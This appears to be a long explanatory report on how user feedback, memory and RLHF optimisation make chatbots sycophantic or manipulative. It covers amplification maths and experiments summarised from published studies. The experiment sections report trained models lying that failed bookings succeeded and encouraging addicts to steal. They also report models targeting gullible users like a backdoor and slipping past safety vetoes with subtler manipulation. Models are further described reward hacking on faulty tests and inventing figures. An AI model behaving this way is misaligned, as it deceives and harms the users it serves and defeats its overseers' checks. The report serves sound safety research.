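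Candidate models often differ because of earlier training on user feedback. Choosing one of Meta's three versions uses at most 1.6 bits of information, but it determines whether users get the full effect of the training on hearts or none of it. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the users who tried it had responded well, but training on ratings had already helped shape that update.

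If users barely respond to the difference between two candidate versions, the choice between them depends mostly on chance and carries little information about what users prefer. Even with a million prompts per version, Meta could only just distinguish the 9.7% rise in hearts from chance.

An A/B test records the candidates and their results, but developers can also select models based on users' reactions without running one. Across ten earlier models, the average score from Meta's reward model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, along with other checks, to decide which models to release. A developer could then reject a candidate because of the hearts that users gave to its predecessors, before any user had tried it.

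Chai applied the same kind of selection to every reply. Choosing from four candidates could make any particular reply at most four times as likely. When the team increased the number to sixteen, conversations grew another 13.6% longer, but it stayed with four because of the higher cost and possible delays. The chatbot's weights never changed, so Chai could have restored the original behaviour at any time by switching off the reward model.

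### Reused outputs

Text from a released model can end up in the training data of the next one. OpenAI, for example, fine-tunes on ideal answers, some of them written by existing models. Irvine and colleagues planned a "data fly-wheel" in which Chai would use the latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn.

A new model trained on an older model's answers can pick up habits that ratings taught the older model, even after the company has stopped using ratings as reward. An odd habit of mentioning goblins, for instance, spread partly through reused outputs. This route usually takes a whole model generation, and it is hard to trace because a flattering answer in a training set looks the same whether it was written by a person or by a model that had learned from users. To get a comparison model free of the ratings' influence, the developer has to remove the reused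 answers as well as the ratings, which requires a record of where each example came from.

Users' prompts can also influence a model by determining which situations its training covers. Even Meta's version that gave no weight to hearts was trained on some prompts from real use, so comparing it with the other two versions measures the effect of the heart score but not the full effect of what users contributed.

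### Memory and conversation history

A chatbot's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Each answer depends on the conversation so far, and many chatbots store notes about the user and add them to later conversations. This kind of change takes effect with the next message. In the simplest case it affects only one user, and the evidence is in that user's conversation history and stored notes.

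Feedback within a conversation can make a model drift much as training would. In 2024 Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes that study's best-known example, in which GPT-4 repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement and the tweets became more toxic. *LCO* defines in-context reward hacking as occurring when a model's later work achieves more of what the user asked for than its first attempt but is less safe. The model is pursuing the goal in its instructions, which are incomplete.

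Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet task on four models. Toxicity tended to rise in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama 3.1. It would rise in about half the runs if there were no trend, so the GPT-3.5 figure is weak evidence. An AI model scored the engagement, and real readers might have reacted differently. All four models are now old, but *COBALT* (2026) found considerable in-context reward hacking in what were then the latest models. In its tests, the models revised their code in response to incorrect test cases.

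A chatbot's notes about a user can also make it more sycophantic. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it memory-induced sycophancy when a stored belief or personal attribute sways an answer that should not depend on it. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes another kind, in which the chatbot confirms a memory it doesn't have because the user implies that it does.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their ordinary queries, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then asked several models for personal advice, with and without a memory profile drawn from each student's history, and measured how often the advice was too agreeable. The profile raised that rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.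 Some of the effect may not depend on knowing the user, since synthetic conversations unconnected to any user raised the rate by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these possibilities more carefully, using invented users and messages designed to invite agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics and science lowered the rate by about 1.5 points, so the content of the profile mattered, not just the extra text.

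The size of the effect in ordinary use is unclear, because the test messages were meant to provoke the failure and real memories are often sparse or wrong. In May 2025 OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. A developer can easily test whether memory is the cause in a single case by deleting the notes, asking the same question several times and comparing the answers.

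Developers can also revise the system prompt, the hidden instructions shared by every user's conversation. Wahi reports that one revision raised the share of explanations that an AI judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary, although the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Such a revision is readable, unlike a change in weights, but its effect on behaviour may be hard to predict from the text. If the company chooses between two prompts by A/B test, users' reactions select the chatbot's behaviour even though the model stays the same.

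### Staff decisions

People decide what to measure, how much weight to give it and when to stop. Han and colleagues report that choosing a user signal at Meta often begins with "vibes" and the checks come later. The team set the weight on hearts by trying several values and comparing the results. They judged the middle version a healthy balance, because its heart score rose strongly while its helpfulness score fell only a little. Usage figures can also lead staff to limit a flaw, as happened when Cursor's team noticed that Composer was editing less.

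Staff can respond to a usage figure even if it is never part of a reward. A team whose managers want more daily use may write warmer example answers, or keep a personality change that it would otherwise have dropped. This can take weeks or months, and the evidence is in launch documents, dashboards and messages between colleagues. Investigators can't rerun these decisions without the figure, as they can rerun training without a reward signal.

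### Which routes create flaws

A created flaw is defined by comparing models with and without feedback training under the same use, so both must receive the same memories and conversation history. If the model without feedback training flatters the user just as much when it sees their profile, the memory has revealed an existing weakness. But if feedback training made the model more responsive to profiles, that training created the extra flattery. The other routes can all create flaws under the conditions in the table.

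| Route | What flows | What acts on it | Speed | Trace | Can it create a flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings as reward | Accepted and rejected answers | Weight updates | Hours at Cursor | Saved versions and reactions | Yes |
| Reward model | Hearts, votes | Reward model, then weight updates | One to two days of training at Meta | Reward model, its data and weight | Yes |
| Engagement as reward | Replies, replacements, return visits | Reward model, then training or choice of reply | Every reply at Chai, once the reward model exists | Labelled logs | Yes |
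| A/B test | Average reactions to each candidate | Launch decision | Half a day to a month at Chai | Candidates and test results | Yes, if the company would otherwise have kept a version without the flaw |
| Reused outputs | Logged or generated text | Fine-tuning | Usually one model generation | Origin of each example, if recorded | Yes, if the text comes from use or from a model that learned from users |
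| Memory and history | Notes, earlier messages | The unchanged model | Next message | Stored notes and chat logs | No, unless feedback training increased the model's response to them |
| Staff decisions | Usage figures | People | Weeks or months | Documents and messages | Yes, if the figures changed the training or the choice of model |

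## How optimisation makes a rare behaviour common

Training on a score makes a behaviour more common if answers that show it tend to score higher than answers that don't. How much more common depends on the difference in score, the strength of the training, and how often the model already behaved that way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out this relation for one kind of sycophancy, agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. The first part of their mathematics applies to any behaviour and any reward signal, including one built from users' ratings.

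### Reweighting the base policy

Besides raising the reward, reinforcement learning usually has to keep the model close to its base policy, the distribution over responses that it had before this training step. Otherwise the model would end up giving only the answer with the highest score, however odd that answer was. The usual compromise is to maximise:

average reward − (1/β) × KL

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the base policy, and β is the optimisation pressure. When β is small, the penalty for moving is heavy and the model hardly changes. The policy that solves this problem exactly is the base policy with its probabilities reweighted:

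π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is its reward and e is about 2.718. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief, the model either agrees or corrects it, and agreeing always scores one unit more than correcting. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. If the model agreed 20% of the time before training, its odds were 1 to 4, or 0.25. At β = 1 the odds become 0.25 × 2.718 = 0.68, which is a rate of 0.68/1.68, or about 40%. At β = 2 they become 1.85, a rate of about 65%.

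| Rate of agreement before training (illustrative) | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 52% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so to work out the optimisation pressure from a company's settings, one must also know how far apart the reward model's scores for different answers are.

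Optimisation cannot raise a rate of zero, because zero times any weight is zero. Language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, so a true zero is rare, but a lower starting rate requires more optimisation pressure. To bring an answer from one in a billion to one in two, β times the difference in reward would have to reach about 21. The model would also have to produce the answer during training before it could be rewarded. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because all answers depend on the same parameters, and rewarding mild praise may make lavish praise more likely even if the model never produced any lavish praise during training.

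### Seven rounds of training

Companies retrain their chatbots repeatedly. If each round uses the previous round's model as its base policy, the weights from each round multiply. Seven rounds at β = 1 multiply the odds by e^7, or about 1,097, the same as one round at β = 7, so odds of 1 to 999 become roughly 1.1 to 1.

In the example, the rate after each round would be 0.27%, 0.73%, 2.0%, 5.2%, 13%, 29% and 52%. The first three rounds add less than 2 percentage points, and the last two add almost 40. A company that compared each release only with the one before might reasonably ignore the early increases, although the behaviour became more than two and a half times as common in each of those rounds.

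If each round instead starts from the original model, every round ends at 0.27%. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that restarting from the base policy was the most robust of the approaches it compared, though it left less room for improvement.

The same simulations also suggest that the advantage may not stay constant at one unit, as the example assumes. Overoptimisation, in which a model exploits errors in its reward model, became milder over successive rounds because the reward models got closer to the standard they were meant to copy. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds. If a reward model favours agreement by mistake, later versions may therefore favour it less. But if the raters themselves favour agreement, a more accurate reward model will copy that preference more closely.

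### Predicting the change before training

Real answers don't all get one of two scores, so a developer needs a more general rule. The first theorem in Shapira and colleagues gives one. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if answers with a high value of one tend to have a high value of the other. Here the averages are over answers from the base policy, before any training.

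In the example with a 20% rate and β = 1, correcting answers have a weight of 1 and agreeing answers a weight of 2.718. The average weight, Z, is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.718 = 1.344. The product of g and the weight averages 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544, and the product of their separate averages is 0.2 × 1.344 = 0.269. The covariance is the difference, 0.275. Dividing it by Z gives 0.205, the rise from 20% to about 40%.

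The right-hand side of the theorem doesn't depend on the trained model, so a developer can estimate which way training will move the behaviour before doing it. They can sample answers from the current model, score them with the reward model, and mark which ones agree with the user.

When the pressure is weak, the weight e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the formula for a single prompt becomes simpler still:

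change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers)

Here p is the rate of agreement before training. Agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and decreases if they score lower.

The factor p(1 − p) makes a confident model's behaviour hard to change. It is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time, 0.16 at 20% and only 0.001 at 0.1%. With a one-unit advantage and β = 1, an agreement rate of 50% rises by 23 percentage points, to 73%, while a rate of 0.1% rises by less than a fifth of a point. The relevant rate is how often the model agrees after the user has stated the false belief. A model can always give the right capital of Australia when asked plainly and still waver when the user thinks it is Sydney.

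Confidence gives less protection against repeated training. When p is small, p(1 − p) is nearly equal to p, so each round adds an amount proportional to the current rate, like compound interest. The factor p(1 − p) is just as small when p is near 100%. Once a model agrees with users 99.9% of the time, an equal reward for correcting them would take as many rounds to lower the rate to 50% as the original reward took to raise it from 0.1% to 50%.

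Under strong optimisation, a behaviour's average score doesn't reliably predict whether it will become more common, because exponential weights strongly favour the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues show this with a case in which agreeing answers all score 1, while most correcting answers score 0 and a few score much higher. Suppose 1% of the correcting answers score 5 and the model initially agrees 20% of the time. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.05, and at β = 0.5 agreement rises to 27%. At β = 1 it falls back to about 22%, and at β = 2 it is below 1%, because the model now almost always gives one of the high-scoring corrections. Conversely, a reward model that penalises agreement on average may still train a model to flatter if it gives a few flattering answers extremely high scores.

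### How raters tilt the reward

The reweighting formula takes the reward as given. If the reward comes from people's choices between two answers, its tilt towards agreement should come from the pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting ones, cannot favour either group.

For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues convert P to log-odds and take the average over mixed pairs, which they call the mixed-pair bias statistic:

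B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If, in every pair, raters choose each answer half the time, B is 0, and if they choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, B is 1. B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones, provided that data are unlimited and raters' choices follow the formula normally assumed in reward modelling. The one-unit advantage in the earlier examples therefore corresponds to raters who prefer agreement 73% of the time. If they preferred it only 60% of the time, B would be 0.41, and a 0.1% rate would take about 17 rounds at β = 1 to reach 50%, instead of seven.

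The reward can tilt towards correction even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. In an invented example, nine out of ten agreeing answers are mildly pleasant and beat a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Overall, raters choose the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. This happens because the logarithm in B gives the rare heavy losses more weight than the many narrow wins.

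Reward models also make errors, and Shapira and colleagues show how large a bias is enough to outweigh them. Suppose the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by 2 percentage points on average, and all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%. Their theorem then guarantees a tilt towards agreement if B is above 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 56% of the time. If the bias is smaller, the errors could cancel or reverse the tilt.

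Raters who like answers that side with the user will reward support for a tax when the user wants it and opposition when the user doesn't. This bias differs from a political one, so balancing the opinions in a dataset does not remove it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices between answers, published by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. A match with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that the crowdworkers would choose an answer. Other things being equal, they also preferred truthful answers, so when one answer is more truthful and the other agrees more with the user, the choice depends on the particular pair.

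Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, in the same dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Much of that gap comes from cases where the user was right. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Raters are right to reward agreement with a correct user, but a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward agreement in general, including when the user is wrong.

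### Raters who wrote the question

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might choose agreement over truth. A rater who doesn't share the user's false belief may still prefer an answer that agrees with it, because agreeing feels kinder or spares the user embarrassment. Or the rater may hold the same belief and think the agreeing answer is correct.

The second reason should be strongest when the rater and the user are the same person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people hold some misconception. People who hold it choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If independent raters judge the answers, they choose agreement 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of the time, so the reward favours correction. If the judges are instead the users who asked the questions, who all hold the misconception, they choose agreement 80% of the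 time. If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, one round of training at β = 1 would lower that rate to 14% with the independent raters and raise it to 50% with the users.

Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic rewards and models when the people who write the prompts also label the answers. If they are right, this is a particular problem for deployment signals, because the user who presses thumbs-up nearly always wrote the prompt. The first reason may also be stronger for users, since a kind answer spares them their own embarrassment. The mixed-pair statistic applies directly when a user picks between two answers shown side by side. For a thumbs-up on a single answer, the equivalent would be whether answers that agree with the user receive a larger share of thumbs-up than answers that correct them.

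The paper does not test the conjecture, and the indirect evidence is mixed. As the conjecture predicts, the preference for agreement with invalid moral or personal claims is much larger on Chatbot Arena (23.4 points), where people vote on answers to their own prompts, than in HH-RLHF (3.4 points), where crowdworkers chose as if the requests were theirs. Over all comparisons, however, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a slightly larger gap in HH-RLHF (10.6 points) than on Chatbot Arena (8.6). The two datasets also differ in their subjects and in the models that wrote the answers, so neither comparison isolates the effect of having written the prompt. It would be easy to test this directly by showing the same pairs of answers to the people who asked the questions and to strangers, and comparing their choices.

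The preference for agreement also varies among users who write their own prompts. In the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, it was stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. On Chatbot Arena, it was also about twice as strong when a wrong answer could do serious harm (16.3 points) as when little was at stake (7.8). In HH-RLHF, it was weaker at high stakes (2.9 points) than at low stakes (12.5).

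### Tests of the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user hints at a mistaken answer or challenges a correct one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can but aren't sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model generate 128 answers, half with instructions to support the user's view and half with instructions to put accuracy first. Public reward models then scored all 128.

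On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer, and similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. This minority of prompts could still make a model more sycophantic overall, because the effect of training depends on the size of the score difference on each prompt and on how much the model's answers vary between agreeing and correcting.

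The measurement may also reflect something other than agreement. The instructions for agreeing answers told the model not to admit that the user might be wrong, which tends to produce confident text, and reward models give confident text higher scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that style could explain part of the difference, and they did not control for length or tone. Some of their prompts are also odd. One example in their paper asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which leaves nothing to correct.

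The reward models in this test were small and public, whereas companies often use larger, private ones. Newer public models do better but still have the problem. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. An older model, from the same DeBERTa family as one used by Shapira and colleagues, then preferred the wrong answer 63% of the time. Four newer models did so between 24% and 58% of the time. Fein and colleagues tried to remove this preference by deleting the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement with the user. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or making something else worse.

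For the second test, Shapira and colleagues applied optimisation pressure through best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers. Chai's reward model did the same with four. Increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β. If U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, selection multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). With N = 16, an answer ranked above 99% of the others becomes about 14 times as likely, while a median-ranked answer almost disappears. The change in any behaviour is again a covariance under the base policy, here between the behaviour and N × U^(N−1). Unlike the formula for training, this one is exact as long as no two answers tie.

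The researchers divided the prompts by whether the reward had favoured agreement or correction in the first test. They then ran best-of-N on a different model, a version of Llama 3 that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the same reward model scored the answers in both tests, the result mainly confirms that a tilt measured on scripted answers carries over to answers that another model writes naturally, and it doesn't show how raters behave.

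Training is harder to predict than selection. The reweighting formula assumes perfect optimisation and a reward model trained on unlimited data, and real training has neither. Shapira and colleagues found that the same Llama model was more sycophantic with reinforcement learning than without it. But they report only a single rate for all prompts, so it's unclear whether the increase came from the prompts where the reward favoured agreement. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase in theory, but they don't test it.

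Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to observing amplification as it happens. They trained copies of a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, using 20 pairs of marking instructions in which one version emphasised a value such as supportiveness and the other its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained on the first version agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. By then, the first group agreed inappropriately in about 40% of answers and the second in about 37%. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to favour agreement, so the experiment doesn't show how common such a bias is. When they drew 20 values at random instead, the difference was positive for some values and negative for others.

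## Experiments that train models on simulated user feedback

A company investigating a fault in a released chatbot usually has to guess how the chatbot would have behaved without its users' feedback. Researchers can remove most of this guesswork by training a small model on feedback themselves and giving it the same kinds of prompt before and after. If the model lies about bookings only after the training, the training created the lying. Other language models play the users in these experiments, because it would be wrong to let people with real addictions talk to a model that is learning to encourage those addictions. Researchers therefore have to argue separately that feedback from real users would change the model in the same way.

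### Thumbs-up from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind, on models that are small by current standards. Most of the results come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model that had already received safety training.

The training method was Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label on each response. Standard reward modelling needs a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, which users seldom provide. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and another model, taking the user's point of view, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, an average of ten each per environment at the default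 setting of 160 conversations. KTO then made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. The updated model held the next round of conversations, and this continued until the ratings stopped rising.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users in three of the four environments, and GPT-4o-mini played them in the fourth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations so that the model being trained never saw the same one twice.

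In the therapy environment, users say they badly want to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble or steal, and give high ratings to a chatbot that supports them in doing it. The model learned to give this support. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction asked for approval to take medicines from work and sell them. The trained model praised the plan, described it as a loan and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.

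In the booking environment, the chatbot tries to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give a low rating if the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea.

In the third environment, simulated users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or neglecting their medication. Those who go ahead have a good experience and may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In the fourth, users ask political questions that reveal their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with those opinions, even extreme ones.

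Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of its advice on harmful actions. It already agreed a great deal with users' politics, so training amplified an existing tendency. The model initially almost never encouraged theft or lied about bookings, but both behaviors became common within a few rounds, even though KTO could reward only what the model happened to produce. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at picking up slight differences between harmless replies that lead towards higher ratings.

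Three versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful. A simpler training method, fine-tuning only on the best-rated conversations, gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

### Two users in a hundred

In the first version of the therapy experiment, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. This was unrealistic, because many people who ask for help with their drinking would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into two groups. Gameable users, whose background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings to harmful replies. The other users were described as independent, and their ratings favoured sound advice. The model received these notes much as a chatbot receives its stored memories of a user.

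Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect appeared to weaken little, if at all, as gameable users became rarer. This fits the amplification formula because the formula applies to each prompt separately and the prompt includes the user's background.

The way training examples were selected may have given the small group more influence than its share of users. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs-up, so if the ranking covered all users together, the gameable 2% could have supplied up to a third of the positive examples. In a real deployment, a minority of users could similarly gain influence by pressing thumbs-up far more often than everyone else.

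The background notes also made the two groups easy to tell apart. Suppose a harmful reply gains a points in rating from a gameable user and loses b points with anyone else, and p is the probability, given what the model has seen, that this user is gameable. The harmful reply pays on average when:

p × a > (1 − p) × b

If the gain a and the loss b are equal, the probability p that a user is gameable has to exceed 50%. When 2% of users are gameable, the odds before seeing any clue are 1 to 49, so the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. If the gain is five times the loss, a clue about ten times as common is enough. Notes that always describe one group as gullible and never the other easily meet either condition, but real users seldom identify themselves so clearly.

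Weaker clues also worked in tests where half the users were gameable. In one test, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes said who was gullible, possibly because its safety training had made it more careful with gullible people. In another test, the researchers removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart. The model struggled when it had to reply at once, but not when the conversation had two turns.

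When gameable users and other users began with identical messages, the model could tell them apart only from the later conversation. In that setting, 75% of conversations with gameable users became harmful, as did 20% of conversations with other users. When a model has little evidence of which kind of user it is talking to, the harm can therefore spread to people whose ratings never rewarded it.

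Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Attackers usually plant backdoors deliberately, but in this experiment ordinary training on ratings produced one that was triggered by a certain kind of user.

### Safety data and vetoes

A company would probably not train on ratings alone, so Williams and colleagues tried two ways of making the training safer. One was to mix in safety examples from HH-RLHF or a similar dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. A model can fit both the safety examples and the user ratings by behaving well in general and badly with the users who reward it.

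In the other defence, GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations before training and vetoed any it classed as harmful. The researchers tried basing the vetoes on a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and negative examples didn't add up when the two were combined.

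In the booking environment, vetoes made the manipulation subtler. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking. GPT-4o-mini's input showed that the booking had failed, and its instructions classed hiding errors from the user as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. The subtler manipulation is probably harder to detect, because a traveller discovers a false confirmation at the airport, while someone talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking failed.

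In the therapy and political environments, filtering failed in a different way. GPT-4o-mini caught most of the bad conversations, and the ones it passed were much milder than the model's usual output, but training on only these borderline cases still made the model harmful. A developer who inspected the filtered training data would have found little wrong with it.

### Benchmarks that missed the change

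Williams and colleagues also ran public benchmarks on the models before and after training. Two of them measure sycophancy. In one, the model answers quiz questions that include hints about what the user believes. In the other, it gives feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions that the user may claim to like or to have written. A third measures how often the model completes a sentence with toxic language.

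Training often had no effect on these benchmark scores, even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's. Models trained with added safety data scored better but remained harmful in the therapy environment. A company relying on these benchmarks could conclude that training on ratings had changed nothing, and then wrongly attribute complaints after release to an older flaw that users had revealed.

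The harmful behaviour carried over to topics not used in training within the same environment, and sometimes to other environments. For example, the model trained to give advice on harmful actions consistently lied about bookings, although it had not been trained to do so. The benchmarks did not detect the change because quiz questions and poems contain none of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

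An AI judge that reads conversations like those used in training can find overt manipulation, but it often failed to recognise subtle manipulation in the booking and advice environments. Outsiders also can't easily run this check, because they don't know what the training conversations looked like.

Newer tests measure manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Testing a model this way before and after feedback training would be more informative than a toxicity score. Detecting targeting would also require separate results for susceptible people.

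Another possible check is to read the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues took a model trained with 10% gameable users and told it to write out its motives before replying. With gameable users, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. In one case it wrote that a man needed a little methamphetamine to keep his job and that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back. The same model answered no when asked directly whether recommending drug use could ever be excusable.

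The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because the model finds a justification for whatever training rewarded. They warn that written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answer. Asking for reasoning can also change the answer. In the booking environment, a model that wrote out its reasoning stopped inventing booking details but still didn't mention the error.

### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

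Users in those experiments wanted something harmful or could not see what the chatbot had done. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a more ordinary kind of feedback, people's choices between two persuasive texts. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write electronics sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

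The model wrote two texts for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, each of whom commented on the texts and chose one. One training method fine-tuned the model on the text that the majority preferred. The other also trained it to predict the comments. GPT-4o then checked what the trained models wrote for 1,024 new items per task, looking for five kinds of bad behaviour.

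| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Trained on winning texts | Trained on winning texts and comments | Relative change, last method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Populist campaign language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | +11.9% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Campaign disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
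| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% | +39.8% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The trained model's posts beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. The largest relative increase in disinformation, 188.6%, was from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. "Disinformation" here means any number or statistic that isn't in the source. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The check misses false claims without numbers and would count a true figure that the model took from outside the source.

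Some of the other increases are too small to mean much. With the method that used comments, Qwen made misleading claims in about four more sales pitches out of 1,024, but repeated runs of the check on that model differed by about five. Qwen also won only 50.1% to 50.5% of comparisons with its original version, so greater success with buyers can't explain much of that increase. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen texts would be a useful control, because it would show how much fine-tuning alone changes the rates.

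The number of Llama's posts containing disinformation fell from about 80 to 68 under one method and 57 under the other. Presumably the audience preferred Llama's posts when they had fewer invented numbers and Qwen's when they had more. Feedback from the same audience can therefore push two models in opposite directions, depending on how else each model's texts differ from one another.

The results also changed with the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with short profiles of age, sex, education, income and place of residence, populist language and misleading sales claims still rose, by an average of 19.3% and 18.0% respectively. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%.

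The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The Llama model with the 6.3-point sales gain had a 5.7% rise in misleading claims, and the one with the 14.0% rise had a 5.9-point sales gain. The abstract's election figures also combine results from two models.

El and Zou checked one result with 38 human participants, who compared pairs of sales pitches for 49 products. Each pair had one pitch from the original Llama and one from the version trained with comments. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% that the simulated buyers had predicted. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made many of them, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests.

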